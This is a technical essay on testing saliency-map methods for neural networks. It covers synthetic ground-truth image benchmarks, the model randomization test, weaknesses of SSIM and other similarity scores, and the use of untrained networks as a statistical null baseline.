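The images contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes, which are made of four square blocks. In the task closest to ordinary object recognition, each image has one shape in a random position and orientation, and the label is T or L. In another task, every image has both shapes. One class has both shapes lighter or both darker than the background, and the other has one lighter and one darker. In two other tasks, each image has either a T in one corner or an L in the opposite corner. The reference map for these two tasks includes both corners, because an empty corner is as informative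 as an occupied one.

The background is random noise, smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. With smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, beat nearly all the saliency methods on the first two tasks. In the moving-shape task, it was the best method for the MLP and close to the best for the convolutional network. Those networks were 99.5% and 100% accurate, so poor training doesn't explain the result.

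The images probably explain why a filter with no access to the weights looks like a good saliency method here. Smoothing removes sharp edges from the background, so the shape's outline is nearly the only edge left. Clark and colleagues themselves warn that the moving shapes stand out more than objects usually do in realistic settings. The images also contain no object that the network should ignore, because each holds either one shape or two that both matter. This lack of a distractor helps the filter, whereas on MNIST it can make a method that uses the weights look as if it doesn't.

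The edge detector that Adebayo and colleagues used as a warning in 2018 would still fail the randomization test, so randomization and comparison with a reference map reveal different faults. If the images included a distractor with equally sharp edges, comparison with a reference map would also reveal the edge detector's fault, because the detector would mark both objects.

### Background that helps without predicting anything

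Clark and colleagues also found that saliency methods usually scored lower with smoothed noise than with unsmoothed noise. They attribute this to suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label on their own but help a model cancel out noise. For example, a network can use a patch of background to estimate how bright the lighting is and correct for it.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two inputs:

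$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

Here $s$ is the signal and $d$ is noise that affects both inputs. If $s=3$ and $d=5$, the inputs are 8 and 5, and subtracting them recovers the 3. A model that computes $x_1-x_2$ has the gradient map $(1,-1)$. This map gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$, even though $x_2$ contains no signal.

In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, so a pixel next to the shape can act as $x_2$. Clark and colleagues count saliency on that pixel as a false positive because they require an important feature to be statistically related to the label. But for someone debugging the network, the mark is correct, because changing the pixel changes the output. Some of the lower scores may therefore come from accurate maps of networks that use the background. The same could happen with the "Where's Waldo?" pages.

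Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, a method that removes such marks. It approximates the model near one image by a linear function, then measures how strongly each input varies with that function's output across similar training images. In the example, the output is $s$, which is unrelated to $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets 0, and a user could not tell from the map that the model needs $x_2$. PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods they tried on XAI-TRIS, as one would expect, because the method and the benchmark use the same definition of importance.

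### Measuring importance on the trained network

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (September 2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate these two ideas of importance: which features determine the label in the data, and which influence a particular model's output. Their framework uses the second. They criticize several tabular-data benchmarks because these fix the correct explanation without examining the model, which may have learned something else. The same criticism applies to image tasks whose reference map comes only from the rule.

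They remove one part $S_j$ of the input at a time and record the change in the trained model's output:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

If a model's output for the correct class is 0.90 for the whole image, 0.30 without one part and 0.85 without another, the importances of the two parts are the drops in output, 0.60 and 0.05. These values describe the model's behavior even if the model is inaccurate or relies on the wrong part.

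For images they adapted FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth of computer-drawn birds with separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The combination of parts determines the class. The original training set includes birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an image unlike any the network has seen. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into white silhouettes on black, which made some classes identical and reduced their number from 50 to 47. They then compared six methods on a ResNet50 with the measured importances:

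| Method | Similarity to measured importance | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient map | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

The last three methods hide parts of the image and measure how the model's output changes. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. The area measures how well a map separates important places from random ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. LIME comes last by one measure and first by the other. It works on whole groups of neighbouring pixels, so it easily separates the bird from the background but not one part of the bird from another. The differences in similarity are also small compared with the standard deviation across images, which was around 0.4 for most methods.

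Removing one part at a time misses evidence that appears twice. If either of two objects is enough for a label, removing one changes nothing, so both get an importance of 0. All pixels in a part also get the same importance, so a saliency map that marks only the tip of a beak loses points even if the network uses only the tip.

### The randomization test on generated shapes

The duplicate problem arises in a dataset from *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022). Each image contains coloured shapes of 10 by 10 pixels, and the label is positive if at least one of them is a cross. If an image has two crosses, removing either one leaves the label positive.

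h-Shap uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an object over all the orders in which the objects could be added. If an image has two crosses, whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the second changes nothing. Each cross comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. To save computation, h-Shap divides the image into quarters and keeps subdividing only the quarters that contribute to the output.

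An appendix to the paper reports one of the few model randomization tests run on generated images. The trained network, with two convolutional and three dense layers, was more than 99% accurate on new images. Teneggi and colleagues replaced all its weights with random values and computed new maps with h-Shap, LIME, Grad-CAM and three other methods based on Shapley values. In the printed examples, every method's map lost its structure, so all six methods passed.

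The images suit the test well, since each can contain both crosses and other shapes. But the result is little evidence of whether such images change the 2018 verdicts. Grad-CAM had already passed in 2018, and Teneggi and colleagues didn't include guided backpropagation. Several of the other methods, including h-Shap and LIME, hide parts of the image and record the output. An untrained network hasn't learned to respond to crosses in particular, so these methods were always likely to pass. Teneggi and colleagues also judged the maps by eye and didn't repeat the test on images with a cross alone, which would have shown whether the other shapes made any difference.

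### Do the results carry over to photographs?

The main objection to generated tasks is that a method may behave differently on photographs. Domeniconi and colleagues admit that their images lack the variety of natural scenes, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues want such benchmarks to complement tests in real applications, not replace them.

Kim and colleagues examined part of this question by replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks were still 93% to 99% accurate, and the complex rules were still harder for the saliency methods. But the methods' scores fell overall, and every method now scored far below 0.5 in its worst bucket, even on the simple rules. A background of random noise caused a smaller drop. Kim and colleagues suggest that results on black images are roughly an upper bound on how well a method will do in realistic settings.

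A black background helps some methods more than others, though. Methods that multiply by the input have to put all their saliency on the objects, while the gradient map and SmoothGrad can also mark the background, which may be why those two scored so much lower. On Yang and Kim's pasted objects, where the backgrounds were photographs, SmoothGrad did better than integrated gradients, the reverse of SMERF's order. In the randomization test, black pixels instead make integrated gradients look worse, so an upper bound for one test may be too pessimistic for another.

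In XAI-TRIS, the effect of photographic backgrounds depended on the network. When the task was to find a shape whose position varied on an ImageNet photograph, the saliency methods still did well on the convolutional network, but their maps for the MLP tended to mark irrelevant parts of the photograph.

Teneggi and colleagues provide the best evidence that results on generated images can carry over to real ones. They repeated their comparison with networks that detected malaria parasites at a certain stage in microscope images of blood, and green traffic lights in street scenes. h-Shap again found the relevant objects more accurately than the other Shapley-based methods. However, they were testing their own method, and they chose tasks with the same structure as the crosses task, in which one instance of the object is enough for a positive label.

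*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings of saliency methods can differ widely between datasets, networks and evaluation procedures, although they stayed consistent during a single training run. In that benchmark, ROAD did no better than simple baselines once the models and datasets became more varied. Because ARCC relies on ROAD, ARCC's good result on drawn shapes may not hold for photographs.

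None of these experiments shows whether a method that passes the randomization test on generated images also passes it on photographs. SMERF could be used to check this, because it has the same objects and rules on black and on stadium backgrounds. An experimenter would only have to randomize both networks and compare each method's maps from before and after randomization.

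## Measuring whether two maps differ

The randomization test needs a rule for when two maps count as different. Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye, and Adebayo and colleagues computed four similarity scores without setting thresholds. The choice of score can determine the test's result, as Grad-CAM's high SSIM showed in 2018, and all four scores fail to detect some differences.

### The four scores

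The Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by saliency and then correlates the ranks. Write $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ for the ranks in maps $A$ and $B$. The score is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_{R(A)R(B)}}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}$$

The signed version of the rank correlation ranks the values as they are, while the unsigned version drops the minus signs first. For the maps $(4,3,2,1)$ and $(4,-3,-2,1)$, the signed correlation is 0.2 and the unsigned one is 1. The signed version suits methods whose negative values mean evidence against the class. The unsigned version is closer to what people see in a display that shows only strength. Neither depends on where the pixels are, so rearranging the pixels of both maps in the same way leaves the correlation unchanged.

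SSIM compares the maps window by window. In one window, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{C_1+2m_Am_B}{C_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2+2c}{C_2+v_A+v_B}$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of each map's saliency in the window, and the covariance $c$ measures how much the two maps vary together. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly blank. For saliency values between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009. The score for the whole map is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1.

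The HOG comparison describes each map by its outlines. It divides the map into cells, records how strongly the values in each cell change in each direction, and joins these records into one list. The score is the ordinary correlation between the two maps' lists. Maps with the same outlines can therefore score high even if one is bright where the other is dark.

### Noise earns an excellent score

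Binder and colleagues proved that SSIM favours noisy methods. As long as the covariance isn't negative, the expected score in a window is lowest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

$$\frac{C_2}{C_2+v_A+v_B}$$

Suppose both maps have the same mean in a window, so that the first fraction in SSIM is 1, and both have a variance of 0.05. If the maps are unrelated, their covariance is 0 and SSIM is $0.0009/0.1009\approx 0.009$, which looks like a near-perfect pass. If their covariance is 0.04, SSIM is $0.0809/0.1009\approx 0.80$, which looks like a failure. A method that returns new random numbers each time, without using the network, would therefore get the near-perfect score.

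Real methods can produce maps that combine noise with a fixed picture that is the same for every network. If the picture accounts for four fifths of the variance, the covariance is 0.04 and SSIM is 0.80. If it accounts for a tenth, the covariance is 0.005 and SSIM is 0.11. The picture doesn't depend on the weights in either case, so the scores differ only because the amount of noise does. Binder and colleagues conclude that the score can't separate the effect of randomizing the model from the noise in the method. This matters most for the gradient map, because the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise even after training.

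Switching to another score doesn't help much. Unrelated maps also have an expected rank correlation of 0. Binder and colleagues tried the mean squared error between maps rescaled to a mean square of 1, for which two unrelated maps with averages near zero have an expected error of 2. The gradient map and integrated gradients came close to 2 in their experiments. (They prefer this rescaling to dividing by the largest value, as in the 2018 test, because the largest value is unstable. If one pixel becomes twice as bright, every other value is halved.)

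SSIM can also err in the opposite direction, giving a high score to windows that are unrelated. In a window where both maps are nearly flat, $C_2$ dominates the second fraction. If the means are equal, both variances are 0.0002 and the covariance is zero, SSIM is still $0.0009/0.0013\approx 0.69$. Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over the image, so many of its windows are nearly flat, which may be why its SSIM stayed high in 2018 even though the map changed. Windows that are blank in both maps score 1, and an MNIST digit has many of these.

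### What remains when the top layers are random

A better score still wouldn't show how much a map should change, because randomizing layers from the top preserves much of the network's behaviour. Units in the trained lower layers respond to the image as strongly as before. The layer above multiplies their values by random weights, but the larger values still usually give products that are larger in magnitude.

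For example, take ten units with an activation of 10 and fifty with an activation of 1, and draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0. If the ten strong units together contribute a positive amount, the probability that the fifty weak ones contribute more is

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{10}{\sqrt{50/10}}\approx 0.07$$

The regions that strongly activate the lower layers will probably dominate a map before and after the upper layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer with five different seeds. The LRP maps still marked the outlines of a fish and a golf flagstick and gave little saliency to the grass.

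Skip connections preserve even more after randomization, because a ResNet block outputs its own input plus whatever its layers compute from it. If the input is 5 and the layers add 1, randomizing the layers might change the sum from 6 to 4.5, which is still close to the original. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 class scores stayed correlated with the old ones, and the LRP map barely changed. An accurate map shouldn't change much in that case, so beyond a certain point, a method can only do better on this test by describing the network less faithfully.

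Randomizing every weight doesn't change the image, so bright pixels still tend to dominate the maps of methods that multiply by the input.

Binder and colleagues suggest that randomizing from the bottom up might work differently, since it destroys the strong activations first. Hedström and colleagues tried both orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Randomizing one layer reduced accuracy to chance in either order, but SSIM dropped faster from the bottom up. The maps from guided backpropagation and a version of LRP had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization but changed clearly with bottom-up randomization. The result for guided backpropagation fits Nie and colleagues' finding that it depends mostly on the convolutional layers. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly between the two orders.

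### Why a lower similarity isn't a better result

Binder and colleagues wanted to explain why guided backpropagation and LRP score badly under randomization but do well in tests that hide the regions each map ranks highest. They compared the methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. In each image, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest average saliency, one after another, and recorded how fast the class probability fell.

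Noise alone could produce much of this gap. A noisy method scores better under randomization because its two maps are less similar, but worse under occlusion because its highest-ranked regions are scattered.

The gap doesn't prove that the randomization test is at fault. Binder and colleagues admit that hiding the regions differently would give different results. They argue that occlusion at least tests maps of the trained network, whereas nobody would deploy a randomized network.

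They advise using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, since a score of 0.01 rather than 0.2 may reflect only extra noise. However, a yes-or-no check still needs a threshold, and random numbers still pass the check.

### Averaging the noise away

Hedström and colleagues tried to remove the noise before comparing the maps. They make $N$ copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and average the resulting maps for each network. If $e_i$ is the original network's map of copy $i$, $\hat e_i$ is the randomized network's map of the same copy, and $\rho$ is a similarity score such as SSIM, the new score is

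$$\rho\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i,\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat e_i\Big)$$

The final number of copies was 50, because the results changed little beyond that. On ImageNet, as the noise objection predicts, the similarity rose strongly for the gradient map and SmoothGrad but barely changed for guided backpropagation and the version of LRP that uses only positive contributions. As a result, the gradient map and SmoothGrad now looked less sensitive to the weights.

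But averaging had only a modest effect, shrinking the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If noise caused most of the difference between methods, averaging should have closed much more of the gap. Some noise may have remained, but most of the gap probably comes from real differences in how the maps respond to the weights.

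Averaging 50 gradient maps also changes what the experimenter is testing, because a user who looks at one gradient map sees its noise. SmoothGrad is itself an average of this kind.

### How complex the map becomes

Their other proposal avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex a method's map becomes once the whole network is random. To measure complexity, Hedström and colleagues sort the saliency values into 100 bins and compute the entropy of the resulting histogram. Let $p_i$ be the share of pixels in bin $i$:

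$$\xi(e)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad \text{score}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If half the pixels of the original map fall in one bin and half in another, its entropy is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If the randomized network's map spreads its pixels evenly over four bins, its entropy is $\log 4\approx 1.39$ and the score is 1. A fake method that returns random numbers fills the bins in much the same way both times, so its score is about 0. This is an advantage over SSIM, which gives such a method a near-perfect result.

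Hedström and colleagues applied the score to ten methods. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST (98.14% accuracy) and Fashion-MNIST (87.44%), and VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. No method was best in every setting, and the margins were small. Even with every layer randomized, no method's map became as complex as pure noise. They take this to mean that all ten methods perform poorly in absolute terms.

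That conclusion assumes that a correct map of an untrained network would be noise. Yona and Greenfeld argue instead that an untrained network does respond to the object in the picture, and that a correct map should show this.

The same assumption may explain why guided backpropagation overtook the gradient map on this score. Nie and colleagues found that training removes patches of the image from the guided backpropagation map, so randomizing the network fills them in again, which should raise the entropy. The gradient map is noisy both before and after randomization, so its entropy has less room to rise. If this explanation is right, the ranking depends more on how each method treats the image than on how well it describes the network.

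The entropy score has another drawback for custom tasks, because a histogram doesn't record where the saliency is. If all the saliency in a map moved from the target to a distractor of the same size, the histogram could stay the same, and the score would then be 0.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves. A test's scores and rankings should stay the same after a small disturbance to the images or the weights but change after a severe one. They combined both requirements into a reliability score with a maximum of 1. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, the original test and its two modified versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The original never scored highest, although many of the differences were within the variation between repeated runs.

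### Leaving out SSIM

*Playing the network backward*, from May 2026, drops SSIM and cites Binder and colleagues for the decision. It uses the unsigned rank correlation and the HOG comparison instead. These are some of the similarities between maps of a trained VGG-16 and of the same network with all its weights randomized, averaged over 565 images:

| Method | Unsigned rank correlation | HOG comparison |
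|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 |
| LRP | 0.341 | 0.457 |

KernelSHAP passes easily under rank correlation but fails badly under HOG. The method divides the photograph into patches whose borders follow the edges in the image, then gives each patch a single value. Changing the weights changes the values but not the borders, which HOG responds to. The opposite problem occurred on a ResNet-50, where the randomized network's output no longer depended on the patches. KernelSHAP and LIME therefore returned constant maps, and the paper counts a constant map as having a similarity of 0.

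The stated reason for leaving out SSIM is that image structure and activation scale can survive randomization and keep the similarity high. This problem affects every similarity score, including the two that remain, and the noise problem also affects at least rank correlation. Leaving out SSIM avoids its inflated values in flat windows, but it doesn't establish how low a similarity has to be for two maps to count as different.

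### Many untrained networks instead of one

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to set the threshold. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that neural network research has a similar problem, since many methods return plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

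Its remedy is to run the whole analysis on many untrained networks. Their scores form a null distribution, which shows what the method produces when there is nothing to find. Let $T$ be the trained network's score, $T_1,\dots,T_B$ the scores of $B$ untrained networks, and suppose that a high score means success. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{1+B}$$

The added 1 counts the trained network as a member of the group. If its score were another draw from the null distribution, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so $p$ would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of untrained networks $B$, but $B$ limits how small $p$ can get. The minimum is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. Making untrained networks takes almost no computation, so most of the computation goes into the maps.

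### A worked test with two objects

Here is an invented example. Each image shows a leaf and a coin in random positions on a plain background, and each object covers a fifth of the image. The label is the species of the leaf, so the leaf is the target and the coin is the distractor. The score is the share of a map's saliency that falls on the leaf, averaged over 500 test images. An experimenter computes it for one trained network and for 99 untrained ones:

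| Method | Trained network | Range over 99 untrained networks | Untrained networks at or above the trained one | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.81 | 0.38 to 0.52 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Method B | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.53 | 6 | 0.07 |
| Edge detector | 0.52 | 0.52 | 99 | 1.00 |
| Random numbers | 0.20 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 55 | 0.56 |

Method A puts far more saliency on the leaf for the trained network than for any untrained one, so it passes. The edge detector scores higher than method B on the trained network, but only because leaves have more edges than coins. It fails because it gives every network the same score. Random numbers also fail, although they would have ranked best in the table by SSIM.

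Method B's result is inconclusive. The method may be insensitive to the network's weights, or it may correctly show that this network also responds to the coin, as the BlockMNIST networks responded to the null block. Replacing the coins and checking whether the class score changes would help distinguish these explanations.

The 500 images make each average more precise, but they don't replace the 99 networks, because each untrained network provides only one draw from the null distribution, however many images the experimenter uses.

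This $p$ only detects an increase in saliency on the leaf. Suppose the network had learned to rely on the coin, and method A correctly put only 0.15 of its saliency on the leaf. Then $p$ would be 1.00 even though the map had clearly changed. To catch changes in either direction, the experimenter can compute a second p-value by counting the untrained networks at or below the trained one, then double the smaller of the two p-values, which gives 0.02 here.

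Testing many methods raises the chance of a false positive, as in the dead salmon study. With ten methods that all ignore training and a threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$ if the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by ten, to 0.005. Reaching a p-value that low requires at least 199 untrained networks.

A p-value is no better than SSIM for ranking methods. With 99 untrained networks, a method that puts 0.55 of its saliency on the leaf could get the same p-value, 0.01, as one that puts 0.81 there. This is consistent with Binder and colleagues' advice to seek only a yes-or-no answer.

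The test works here because the experimenter knows where the target is. Without a target, one could compare each of the 100 networks' maps with those of the other 99 and check whether the trained network's are unusually different. The gradient method could easily fail that test, because its maps for untrained networks are unrelated noise and already differ from one another as much as they differ from the trained network's.

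An untrained network is also an easy baseline to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives that keep some of the training, such as partly trained networks and trained networks with one block reset. For the leaf and the coin, the most informative baseline would be networks trained to name the coin. This takes much more compute because each network needs its own training run, but 19 of them are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05.

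### The same baseline outside saliency

The examples in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* come from language models and use probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, and researchers often treat its accuracy as a sign of what the network has learned. In the first experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether 1,000 film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

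For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, as a digit survives a pass through random filters.

Some findings hold up against this baseline. A third set of probes used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's input representation already explained about 45% of the variation, and the output of random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random layers, so training had added something, but this margin was much smaller than the margin over guessing.

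Automated scores have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into many features, each meant to represent one idea. The autoencoders' automated interpretability scores barely differed between trained and random transformers. A high score on a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned, without a random model's score for comparison.

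A baseline of untrained networks also helps interpret a large difference. Besides comparing maps, *Playing the network backward* measures how differently two networks pass a signal backward from the class score to the image. The distance is 0 if the signal takes the same paths with the same probabilities, and 1 if the two networks share no path. Over 500 pairs of VGG-16 networks with independent random weights, the average distance was 0.94 for the version of the measure that corresponds to the gradient map. The average is below 1 because the signal often stops early in both networks. A trained and a randomized VGG-16 at a distance of 0.94 are therefore as different, by this measure, as two unrelated networks are on average.
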